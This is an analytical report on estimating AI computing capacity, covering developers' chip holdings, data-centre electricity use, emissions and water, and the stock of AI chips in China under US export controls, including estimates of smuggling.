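Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's computing capacity from the $16.3 billion the company reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. Dividing that spending by typical rental prices gave 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power figures. The agreement is good support for the estimate because spending and power are different kinds of evidence. The estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power.

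The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. The estimate that it had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors, so it may be biased. Epoch AI assumes that about half of that power went to Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt than Blackwells. The exact share matters little, since raising it from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity by only 15%. A larger problem is that Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, although it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power according to the memo. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

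Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind's models used 1.58 million H100e. It starts with Google's 5 million H100e and assumes that 69% of them, or about 3.4 million, were running. Google has said that about half of its AI computing capacity goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. Google has not disclosed either share.

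The estimate for Meta has a similar weakness, because Meta does not say how many chips it uses to run the large AI models that choose the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI assumes, partly because of remarks on a podcast, that Meta's AI lab had about half of the company's running chips, and it calls its own range "vibe-sy".

The estimate for SpaceXAI is the most certain because most of its chips were at two known sites, Colossus 1 and the first part of Colossus 2, which together had about 554,000 H100e. The main uncertainties are how much capacity the company rented and whether part of the next phase was already running. Epoch AI's description of its methods gives an estimate of 635,000 H100e, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000, which is slightly higher than the estimate in the launch announcement.

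In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) together had fewer than 4 million H100e. The September figures add up to about 3.5 million, but they build on the earlier estimates, so the agreement is not an independent check.

The five developers together had about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably running. If installation took two quarters instead of one, the world total would fall to 12 million and the estimates for DeepMind and Meta would also fall, leaving the five with about 47%. Under either assumption, more than half of the world's running AI chips were used for work other than that of these five developers. Companies also use AI chips for recommendation systems, smaller language models, image and video generation, robotics and biology, but Epoch AI does not estimate how much computing capacity each use takes.

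The boundary between a developer's capacity and a cloud company's is also unclear. When customers used OpenAI's models through Microsoft, Microsoft supplied the chips, and Epoch AI leaves them out of OpenAI's total. Including them might raise that total by as much as 25%. When customers use Anthropic's models through Amazon, Anthropic pays for the chips, and Epoch AI counts them in Anthropic's total. They probably made up about a tenth of Anthropic's capacity in 2025.

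Who uses a chip can also change much faster than who owns it, and a dataset of owners would not show the change. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX, which merged with xAI, still owns the chips, but one of SpaceXAI's competitors now uses them. SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google from October 2026.

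### Counting from data centres

Researchers can also trace chips by looking for the data centres that house them. Satellite images show when a data centre's buildings and cooling equipment are finished, permits can reveal its power supply, and companies sometimes announce how many chips a site has. Unlike sales figures, this evidence can show whether chips are ready to run and which country they are in.

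Comparing chip counts at known sites with sales estimates works well for a few very large sites. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle's data centre in Abilene, Texas, had about 100,000 Blackwells, or 250,000 H100e, by September 2025. It separately estimates from financial data that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e from Nvidia in the first three quarters of that year. It is plausible that half of Oracle's purchases went to its biggest project, so the two estimates are consistent. The method can fail badly when researchers have to guess what share of all chips the known sites hold, as the Trainium2 overestimate shows.

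In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) tried to cover many more sites. They searched company announcements, lists of supercomputers and records of AI models, and found about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. To qualify, a system had to be on one campus and have at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at the time. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so a new system needed roughly 2,000 similar chips.

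Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They could calculate this share only by comparing their total with estimates of chip production and sales. The dataset includes about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs but few of Google's TPUs, because Google rarely says where it installs them.

Air Street Press's count has a similar gap. It lists 460,904 deployed Hopper GPUs, about 12% of the 4 million that Nvidia said it had shipped outside China by October 2025. Colossus 1 accounts for 200,000 of the listed GPUs. For Blackwell, it lists about 120,000 deployed chips, 4% of the 3 million that Nvidia had shipped by the same date, even though Air Street Press made its count more than eight months after that date.

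Installation delays can explain only a small part of these gaps. Even if installation took two quarters, about 60% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025 would have been running by then. Most of the missing chips must therefore be in data centres that the site datasets have not identified, or in clusters too small to include. Site data can confirm that a company has at least a certain number of chips, but a site's absence from the data is not evidence that the chips are idle or that the sales estimate is too high.

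### Location, training and foreign customers

For most chips, no public dataset shows which country they are in. Epoch AI assigns chips to companies, not places, and its data on large data centres cover only a minority of the world's stock. American companies often build data centres abroad, so the 71% of chips owned by the five hyperscalers is not the share located in the United States.

Pilz and colleagues place about 75% of the computing power in their dataset in the United States and 15% in China. They believe these shares are broadly representative, but the dataset is missing 80–90% of capacity, so this depends on whether they were equally likely to find systems in every country. If they were only half as likely to find Chinese systems as others, China's true share would be about 26%.

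Nvidia attributed 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025 to "sovereign AI", its name for projects supported by governments outside the United States. It named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main customers. The term has no clear definition, and companies seem to own most of the projects, so the 15% cannot simply be added to any country's total.

Chip counts also cannot show how much capacity goes to training models and how much to running them, because the same chips can do both. Reported spending suggests that OpenAI used more of its capacity for research, which includes training, than for serving users in 2024, and divided it about equally between the two in 2025. Most of the research capacity in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of new models. Other developers have published less about how they divide their capacity. Epoch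 AI has no data on how busy the chips are, so it counts a rented chip as used even when the chip is idle.

Cross-border chip rentals are hard to see in any of these datasets. Oracle, for example, rents AI chips to ByteDance, reportedly in data centres outside China. The ownership dataset counts those chips as Oracle's, and the dataset on users does not yet include any Chinese developers. Even a complete list of sites would show only where the chips are, and customers can use them from another country.

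## Can chip sales show how much electricity AI uses?

Chip sales give a good estimate of how much power the world's AI chips could draw if they all ran at full speed. They are much less reliable for estimating how much electricity the chips use in a year, because that also depends on how heavily operators use them, which operators rarely publish.

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over time. For data centres, the usual units are gigawatts (GW) of power and terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy. A site that draws one gigawatt for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 TWh. To get from chips to energy, researchers multiply five quantities:

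energy = number of chips × TDP × overhead × average load × hours.

Thermal design power (TDP) is roughly the highest power a chip can draw continuously. *EnergAIzer* (2026), a paper on predicting the power use of GPUs, gives 700 watts for the H100 and 1,200 watts for the GB200. The overhead is the extra power allowed for servers, networks and cooling. The average load is the average power the equipment draws, as a share of its maximum.

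Even the TDP is not public for some chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains the power figures in an earlier dataset of GPU clusters, lists no TDP for Google's TPU v5p or for some Chinese chips.

### What the overhead contains

According to the sales dataset's documentation, a data centre draws roughly twice the total TDP of its chips. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI broke down the overhead for data centres with Nvidia's GB200 racks. For each watt of chip TDP, the rest of the server needs 0.53 watts, and switches and other computing equipment need 0.21 watts. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses add 0.70 watts, bringing the total to 2.44 watts.

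Power usage effectiveness (PUE) covers only the cooling, lighting and electrical losses:

PUE = power used by the whole facility ÷ power used by its computing equipment.

The PUE here is 2.44 ÷ 1.74, or 1.4. Multiplying the chips' TDP by PUE alone would leave out the rest of the servers and the network, making the estimate more than 40% too low.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the energy footprint of open-source models, estimates energy use by multiplying GPU-hours by the power of the GPU and by PUE. When the power hasn't been measured, it uses the TDP and treats the result as an upper bound, because GPUs typically draw 60–80% of their TDP. But measurements in Berkeley Lab's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2024) imply that a server with eight H100s draws about 7.9 kilowatts during intensive training. The chips' combined TDP is only 5.6 kilowatts, so the supposed upper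 bound is well below the server's actual consumption.

The PUE of 1.4 is also a peak value, for a data centre running at full load. It is the right figure for sizing the site's power supply, but annual energy use depends on the average PUE, which can be much lower. Berkeley Lab's updated *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) gives an average of 1.145 for American AI facilities in 2024. That figure comes from a simulation of cooling systems, not from meter readings.

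Multiplying Epoch AI's overhead for servers and networks (1.74) by that average (1.145) gives almost exactly 2. The rough doubling is therefore reasonable for annual energy use, and PUE accounts for about a quarter of the increase. Doubling would be too low for less efficient sites. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation, uses an average PUE of 1.49 from a European survey, which would raise the total overhead to 2.6.

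### A worked example

When Epoch AI launched the dataset, it put the power demand of the chips alone at 10 GW. Doubling that to account for the rest of the facility gives about 20 GW. Running at full power for all 8,760 hours of a year, the equipment would use about 175 TWh. At an average load of 60%, it would use 105 TWh.

A later estimate from Epoch AI is 30 GW, about the peak demand of New York State. It covers chips sold through the end of 2025, which raises their combined TDP to about 12 GW, and it uses an overhead of 2.5 instead of 2. The 30 GW figure is the power needed to run every chip at full load at the same time. Running at 30 GW all year would use 263 TWh, more than half of what the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates all the world's data centres used in 2025.

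The example also treats the stock of chips as constant, although sales grew rapidly during the year. If the total power of the chips doubled steadily between January and December, the average over the year was 72% of the December figure. The 105 TWh is therefore what the December stock of chips would use over the following year, rather than what chips used in 2025.

### How hard do the chips work?

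Berkeley Lab calculates a server's average power from two states:

average power = operating power × share of time working + idle power × share of time idle.

The H100's operating and idle power are fairly well known because researchers have measured them. A server with eight H100s is rated at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts. In tests, it drew 7.8 kilowatts while training a language model with 13 billion weights, but only 4.6 kilowatts while training a small image model in small batches. When idle, it drew about 18% of its rated power. Berkeley Lab assumes that AI servers draw 70% of their rated power when working and 20% when idle.

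How much of the time the servers are busy is less certain. Smith and colleagues assume that training servers are busy 80% of the time, which gives an average load of 60%. They assume that inference servers will be busy only 20% of the time in 2030, which gives an average load of 30%. Companies need enough servers to meet peak demand, and many of those servers are mostly idle the rest of the time. As of 2024, training accounted for about 35% of the power of AI servers, so the average load across all of them was about 40%. At that load, the chips in the worked example would use 70 TWh instead of 105.

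These percentages come from conversations with experts. Berkeley Lab's 2024 report assumed that inference servers were busy 40% of the time, twice the later figure for 2030. Smith and colleagues found no measurements that could show which figure was right. The experts disagreed about idle power, and some thought it could reach 50% of rated power in commercial data centres because operators keep servers ready to respond quickly. In that case, the average load of inference servers would be 54% instead of 30%, even if they did no more work.

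*The Model Parking Tax* (2026) shows that estimates of total electricity use can remain uncertain even with good measurements of a single chip. It measured the extra power that idle GPUs use to keep models loaded, and applied the result to the 3.76 million data-centre GPUs that Nvidia reportedly shipped in 2023. If 35% of them were idle, each using an extra 40 watts, they would waste 462 gigawatt-hours a year. The plausible range is 92 to 1,745 gigawatt-hours, mostly because the number of GPUs and how often they are idle are uncertain.

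The table below changes one assumption at a time in the worked example, which starts from an overhead of 2, a load of 60% and all chips installed.

| Assumption | Range | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average load | 36–75% | 63–131 TWh |
| Share of chips installed | 60–100% | 63–105 TWh |
| Overhead | 1.9–2.5 | 100–131 TWh |

The lowest load is the average that Berkeley Lab's assumptions imply for 2030, when inference will make up more of the work. An installed share of 60% corresponds to a delay of two quarters between sale and operation. This share probably overstates the delay's effect on electricity use somewhat, because it measures computing power. The chips not yet running are newer and do more computing per watt, so they would account for a smaller share of electricity use than of computing power.

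The result ranges from 36 TWh with every assumption at its lowest to 164 TWh with every assumption at its highest. Average load affects it most, while a 10% error in the number of chips changes it by only 10%.

### Berkeley Lab's estimates for the United States

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, estimates the electricity use of all American data centres, including those that do no AI work. It adds up recent years' shipments of servers and chips, using data from IDC and Omdia, to get the number of servers in use. It then multiplies that number by the servers' average power and adds the power used by storage, networks and cooling. Its 2024 report estimated 176 TWh for 2023, or 4.4% of American electricity use, and projected 325–580 TWh for 2028, according to the lab's summary.

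Smith and colleagues estimate 192 TWh for 2024 and 649 TWh for 2030. The range for 2030 is 521–843 TWh, but it is not a 90% interval, because its ends combine the lowest or the highest values of all the uncertain assumptions. Smith and colleagues also changed some of the assumptions separately:

| Change in assumptions | Effect on electricity use in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Inference servers busier, with higher idle power | +20.6% |
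| 15% fewer AI chips installed | −10.8% |
| AI chips last four years instead of five | −9.1% |
| 15% more custom chips, such as TPUs | +2.4% |

As in the worked example, the largest effect comes from how the chips run.

The shipment data have some of the same weaknesses as open chip estimates. IDC's analysts also estimate the revenue from AI chips and divide it by modelled prices, although they consult server makers and memory suppliers as well. In newer editions of its forecasts, IDC has cut the number of AI chips expected in 2030 by as much as half while raising expected revenue, because companies are buying fewer but more powerful chips. IDC has no separate American figure for custom chips, so Berkeley Lab assumes that all of them are in the United States.

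The chip counts do not match Epoch AI's either. Berkeley Lab's model includes just over 7 million AI chips for 2024, including about 5.1 million GPUs. Epoch AI's January table lists about 4.3 million Nvidia and AMD chips worldwide for the same year. IDC probably includes cheaper, low-powered GPUs that Epoch AI leaves out, which would affect the electricity estimate less than the chip count. But IDC's GPU total for 2024 consists mainly of H100s and H200s, so cheaper models may not explain the whole difference. Outsiders cannot check this because IDC sells its data.

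### The International Energy Agency's estimates

The IEA makes similar estimates for the whole world. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* reported that expected shipments of AI servers over the next few years were a key input to the agency's 2025 projections. Smith and colleagues describe the IEA's method as broadly consistent with theirs. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* estimated that all data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity.

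The agency's 2026 report raises this to 485 TWh for 2025 and projects 950 TWh for 2030. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the consumption of AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025 and will triple between 2025 and 2030. That is a 4.5-fold increase from 2024 to 2030, which is consistent with the agency's earlier projection that their consumption would more than quadruple.

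The growth rates also put an upper limit on how much electricity AI-focused data centres used. All data centres together used about 70 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024. If consumption at AI-focused sites grew by 50%, a third of their 2025 consumption was new. That third cannot have exceeded 70 TWh unless other data centres used less than before, so AI-focused sites used at most about 210 TWh. The 105 TWh in the worked example and the 70 TWh that follows from Berkeley Lab's assumptions about load are both well below this limit.

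In its 2025 report, the IEA projected about 430 TWh for the United States in 2030, a third less than Smith and colleagues projected. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to assumptions about shipments, so even similar models can diverge this much over five years.

### An estimate from packaging capacity

Some researchers don't use sales figures. In *Artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Joule*, De Vries-Gao (2025) started from TSMC's capacity for CoWoS packaging. Analysts estimated this capacity at about 327,400 wafers in 2024, including some 158,000 for Nvidia. He assumed that 43,000 of Nvidia's wafers went to Blackwell chips, at seven per wafer, and the rest to H100s and related chips, at 29 per wafer. That makes about 3.6 million Nvidia chips, only 4% below Epoch AI's estimate from revenue.

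Multiplying the number of Nvidia and AMD chips made in 2023 and 2024 by their thermal design power (TDP) gave 3.8 GW. The two companies had used 57% of TSMC's packaging capacity, so the total for all designers could be 6.7 GW if the other chips drew as much power per wafer. Servers and networks added 79%, raising the total to 6.8 GW for Nvidia and AMD, or 12.0 GW for all designers. With an average load of 65% and a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2, which means that cooling and other overhead add 20%, these systems would draw 5.3–9.4 GW on average, or 46–82 TWh over 2025.

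The two ends of that range differ mainly in which companies they include. Also varying the load between 55% and 75% and the PUE between 1.1 and 1.3 would widen the range to about 36–102 TWh. Using Berkeley Lab's average load of about 40% would lower the original range to 28–50 TWh.

In the same article, de Vries-Gao projected that AI systems could draw 23 GW by the end of 2025 if TSMC doubled its packaging capacity again. This is an average draw, while Epoch AI's 30 GW is a maximum. De Vries-Gao's projection implies chips with a combined TDP of about 16 GW, compared with Epoch AI's 12 GW.

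The change from Hopper to Blackwell probably explains part of the gap. A wafer with 29 H100s yields chips with a combined power of about 20 kilowatts. Morgan Stanley estimated that a wafer holds 14 Blackwells, which at 1,000 watts each come to 14 kilowatts. The total power of the chips therefore less than doubled when the number of wafers doubled. Some chips packaged late in the year also would not have counted as sold by December.

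### Why the totals differ

| Source | What it covers | Estimate | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab, 2024 | All US data centres | 176 TWh in 2023 | 325–580 TWh in 2028 |
| Smith and colleagues | All US data centres | 192 TWh in 2024 | 521–843 TWh in 2030 |
| IEA | All data centres worldwide | 485 TWh in 2025 | 950 TWh in 2030 |
| de Vries-Gao | AI systems made in 2023 and 2024, worldwide | 46–82 TWh in 2025 | 23 GW at the end of 2025 |

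The current estimates differ mostly because they cover different things. Berkeley Lab and the IEA include ordinary servers that run websites, store files and process payments. De Vries-Gao includes only AI hardware made in 2023 and 2024. These totals can't be used interchangeably without adjusting for region, year and type of data centre.

More importantly, the projections differ because they make different assumptions about how many chips companies will buy and how heavily they will use them. Better sales data would improve estimates of the number of chips but would not show how heavily they are used.

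### The objection that analysts lack basic data

Eric Masanet, Nuoa Lei and Jonathan Koomey, who specialise in data-centre energy use, argue that public data are too poor for reliable estimates. Summarising their case in *Our new article in Joule*, Koomey (2024) writes that models that start from individual pieces of equipment will never be "a perfect crystal ball", but could soon become much more useful if analysts had the data they need. Without those data, analysts may have to take shortcuts that are more uncertain and harder to defend. Koomey and Masanet also write in *Understanding AI Energy Use* that many recent assessments of AI "lack rigor".

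Koomey and Masanet helped develop the shipment-based method that Berkeley Lab uses, and they worked on the lab's 2024 report. They are concerned about the quality of the inputs and about forecasts that extend a recent trend for many years, not about the use of shipments itself.

Berkeley Lab has itself overestimated power use by extrapolating past growth. In 2016, as part of a 13-year extrapolation to 2020, it assumed that the power of the largest conventional servers would keep growing by 7% a year, reaching 20 kilowatts each. Its 2024 report uses 10 kilowatts, about what the most powerful ones draw today. Growth of 7% a year multiplies a quantity by 2.4 over 13 years, so a modest error in the rate becomes a large error in the result. Electricity companies' forecasts of demand have also consistently been too high.

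Estimates of past electricity use can change too. The 2016 report estimated that American data centres used 70 TWh in 2014, and the 2024 report lowered that figure to 58 TWh. This 17% revision, made ten years later, is a reason for some caution about estimates for last year.

The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that estimates rest on different assumptions about shipments and workloads, but argues that grid planners still need more detailed forecasts because demand may rise faster than their usual methods allow for. New transmission lines can take four to eight years to build, so planners who ignore forecasts until the data are perfect could leave a region short of power.

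Recent forecasts have also held up reasonably well. Smith and colleagues now expect American data centres to use 464 TWh in 2028, near the middle of the range Berkeley Lab gave in 2024. The IEA reports that growth in 2025 matched its projection. But these are weak tests, because both organisations compare an old estimate with a new one from a similar model, not with electricity meter readings. Berkeley Lab's 2028 estimate also changed little partly because some revisions offset each other. The lab now assumes more powerful servers but less busy inference servers.

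The objection is strongest for average load, because companies mostly keep the necessary data private. Google researchers reported that machine learning used 10–15% of the company's energy between 2019 and 2021. Google has since stopped publishing such figures, and in 2024 it described separating AI from other work as "not meaningful". European reporting rules cover PUE and total electricity use but not how intensively operators use their AI hardware, according to *From Chips to Grids*, a report on AI and electricity by the think tank interface.

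### Location, emissions and water

Chip sales do not show which power grid supplies the chips, and emissions depend heavily on the grid. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) gives greenhouse gas emissions of about 7 grams per kilowatt-hour in Sweden, 43 in France and 554 in Poland. The 105 TWh from the worked example would produce 0.7 million tonnes of emissions on the Swedish grid and 58 million tonnes on the Polish one. Knowing the country is not always enough to estimate emissions, because they range from 110 to 514 grams per kilowatt-hour within the United States.

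Xie and colleagues therefore started from buildings instead of shipments. They compiled a list of 9,946 data centres and used evidence such as power capacity and liquid cooling to identify those designed for AI. These had a capacity of 13.8 GW in 2024, two-thirds of it in the United States. De Vries-Gao's 12 GW of AI systems would need a similar amount, 14.4 GW, at full load with a PUE of 1.2. The agreement is encouraging but partly coincidental, because some of those systems were not yet installed and some of the buildings are also used for other work.

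Xie and colleagues estimate emissions of 20.4 million tonnes in 2024, with a range of 19.3 million to 21.0 million. This range is almost certainly too narrow, because it covers uncertainty about how the facilities run but not about which ones do AI work or how much their grids emit. Xie and colleagues expect emissions to reach 68.7 million tonnes in 2030 under current policies.

Some data centres also generate their own power, usually from natural gas, to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Two identical clusters in the same state could therefore have very different emissions. The IEA expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas generation to supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

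Even an accurate annual total is not enough to plan a local grid. Smith and colleagues' figure of 649 TWh for 2030 works out to an average of 74 GW, but they estimate that data centres would need about 148 GW of grid connections, because sites typically use only around half of the capacity they request. AI data centres can also change their power draw by more than 50% of their rated capacity within a second, according to the IEA, so operators may need batteries to smooth the supply.

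Water use also depends on location. *Measured from the feed* puts the average for European data centres at about 0.7 litres per kilowatt-hour, with a range of 0.5 to 0.9. If that average applied everywhere, cooling the computing equipment in the worked example would take about 64 billion litres a year. But some cooling systems use much less water than others, and the power stations that supply the electricity use water too.

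### Queries, models and manufacturing

A total for all chips cannot show how much electricity one query uses. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If all conventional internet searches were simple AI text queries, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use. But generating a video or running an AI agent on a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. If users sent ten times as many queries and each took a tenth of the energy, total electricity use would stay the same, and someone with only chip data would see no difference.

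Estimating the energy used to train one model requires the number of hours each chip was used, the power of the servers and the PUE. Developers sometimes publish the hours, but sales data do not contain them. Dividing a company's electricity use by the number of its models would be misleading, because experiments, failed runs and services for customers all use the same chips.

All these figures also leave out the energy needed to make the chips. Unlike operating energy, this is the same whether a chip runs all year or sits in storage, so sales data are a natural starting point for estimating it. The estimate also requires the manufacturing energy for each type of chip, including its memory and packaging. Wherever the chips end up, much of the electricity used to make them comes from the grids of Taiwan and South Korea, where TSMC and the largest memory makers have most of their factories.

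## What can open data show about chips in China and about export controls?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies still have four sources of computing power: they can import the chips that the rules allow, buy from Chinese designers, buy smuggled chips, or rent chips that stay in other countries. ChinaTalk estimated each source separately, using data up to about the end of 2025:

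| Source | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' accounts |
| Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports and analysts' estimates |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Court cases and press investigations |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Known projects and an allowance for unknown ones |
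| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

Legal imports are the easiest to estimate because the sellers are listed companies. Nearly all sales of the chips Nvidia designed for China went there, and one of them, the H20, makes up almost half of the legal total. The main uncertainty is how many A100s went to China before the controls, because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide.

In a companion article, Nick Corvino estimated how much computing power Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at roughly 2.8 million H100e. The two authors compared results only after they had finished. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident in its number only to within an order of magnitude.

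A reader commenting on the article cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100e if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, or 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit operations. ChinaTalk's total, excluding rented chips, is 1.8 million H100e.

Epoch AI gets a similar result for chips inside China. It counts roughly 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and domestic production, and about 660,000 from smuggling. The first figure leaves out most of the smaller Chinese designers. Its newest estimate uses customs records. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself, and 72% in the United States.

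### How many chips did Huawei make in 2025?

Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e from Chinese designers. In April 2026 Epoch AI reported that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of computing power, at least on paper. But estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 805,000 (SemiAnalysis), with Bernstein at 700,000.

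The two high estimates differ by 15% in the number of chips but by more than 40% in computing power, because SemiAnalysis's estimate includes 653,000 910Cs, Huawei's best model at the time, and Bernstein's includes only 350,000. This assumes the rest were older 910Bs, each worth about a third of an H100, which puts the totals at about 550,000 H100e for SemiAnalysis and 390,000 for Bernstein.

The Commerce Department's figure was a June 2025 forecast of how many AI chips China would make that year. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, lists two other estimates from the same period. People familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000 chips. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because it was short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each 910C contains two dies, so 1.5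 million dies would be enough for 750,000 chips. The high estimates are therefore close to the number of chips Huawei had enough dies to make, while the low ones are close to what it could have made with a memory shortage.

Huawei also had foreign parts. TSMC made nearly 3 million Ascend dies for it in 2023 and 2024, in violation of the controls. Before the United States restricted foreign memory stacks in December 2024, Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million of them, enough for 1 million to 2 million Ascends. A teardown of a 910C found TSMC dies and Korean memory. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascends in 2025. The Commerce Department may have counted only what Chinese factories could make on their own, so its number and Epoch AI's could both be roughly right.

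Under McGuire's deliberately aggressive assumption of 800,000 chips, Huawei would have produced only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025. With 400,000 chips, it would have produced less than 3%. Uncertainty about Huawei's output hardly changes the comparison with Nvidia, but it greatly affects estimates of China's own total. If all the chips were 910Cs, the difference between 200,000 and 800,000 chips would be about 460,000 H100e, as much as all of China's legal imports.

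### Huawei's memory shortage

For 2026, Epoch AI estimated Huawei's output from the memory available for each type of chip:

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably made in China | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The total of 1.5 million matches Huawei's own expectations, as reported by the Wall Street Journal. It is equivalent to 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. Even at the extremes of its intervals, Epoch AI puts Huawei's share at no more than 6%.

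Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei could produce about 1 million H100e in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Smuggling ten times as much memory as it could get from Chinese suppliers would raise that to only about 11%. Measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, Huawei's output without smuggled memory would be 3.2% of Nvidia's. These projections depend on SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will increase its HBM production twentyfold between the end of 2025 and 2028. They could be far off, but Huawei would need many times the projected output to get close to Nvidia.

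Satellite images offer a partial check on how much Huawei hardware is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia building by building. Epoch AI infers that a building is operating from signs such as water vapour above cooling towers, parked cars, and the coloured traces that moving fans leave in an image. One building was running in June 2025, a second by May 2026 and a third by August. Together they have an estimated 81,000 H100e and use 170 megawatts for computing equipment. That is about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with 690 for Nvidia's H100 and 1,210 for the GB200.

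Horinger has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre. It accounts for about an eighth of the Huawei computing power that ChinaTalk counted through 2025, so most of Huawei's chips must be elsewhere. The images do not show which chips the site uses, and Epoch AI assumes they are 910Bs and 910Cs. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's data on computing clusters, advised treating the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

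### From court cases to a smuggling estimate

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) starts with the chips that prosecutors or journalists say smugglers diverted in 2024 and 2025. These cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e.

Two cases make up almost 90% of the total. In the first, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. Epoch AI counts these servers as 141,000 H100e. Prosecutors allege that most of them went on to China, but the indictment specifies only $510 million worth. In the second, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100e, although nobody has shown that they all reached China.

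Epoch AI therefore discounts the cases before using them. It assumes that about 80% of what the reports claim is accurate, with a range of 61–94%, and adjusts individual cases further. For example, it counts between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers and allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

Epoch AI then divides the result by its estimate of the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have detected. The central value is 25%. No one has measured this share for chips, so Epoch AI borrowed from research on tax evasion, where the detection rate is about 25%, and corporate fraud, where it is about 33%. The study gives a very wide range, 10–80% in the main text but 10–60% in a note.

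The median estimate from the diversion cases is about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that interval comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, which is unmeasured. At a detection rate of 25%, the median implies that about 130,000 of the documented 282,000 H100e remained after the discounts. With the same 130,000, a rate of 10% would give 1.3 million H100e, and a rate of 80% would give about 160,000.

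Epoch AI based a second estimate on the black market inside China, where selling the restricted chips is legal. It multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells, following earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, and Epoch AI used a range of 38 to 150. Each seller could sell from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI also assumed that sellers handle about 82% of smuggled chips and that buyers arrange the rest themselves. This method gives about 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

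The published estimate is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It is a weighted average of the two estimates, with more weight on the one based on diversion cases. Averaging makes the interval narrower than either original, which is justified only if their errors are largely independent. But the two methods share some evidence. Some of the Supermicro servers that reporters saw for sale in China may be the same ones that prosecutors say left through the front company.

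Other estimates are lower but not independent. CNAS estimated 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone, and ChinaTalk used that figure as the starting point for its total of 452,000 H100e. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 in response to news of the Supermicro case, so another large indictment could change the estimates considerably.

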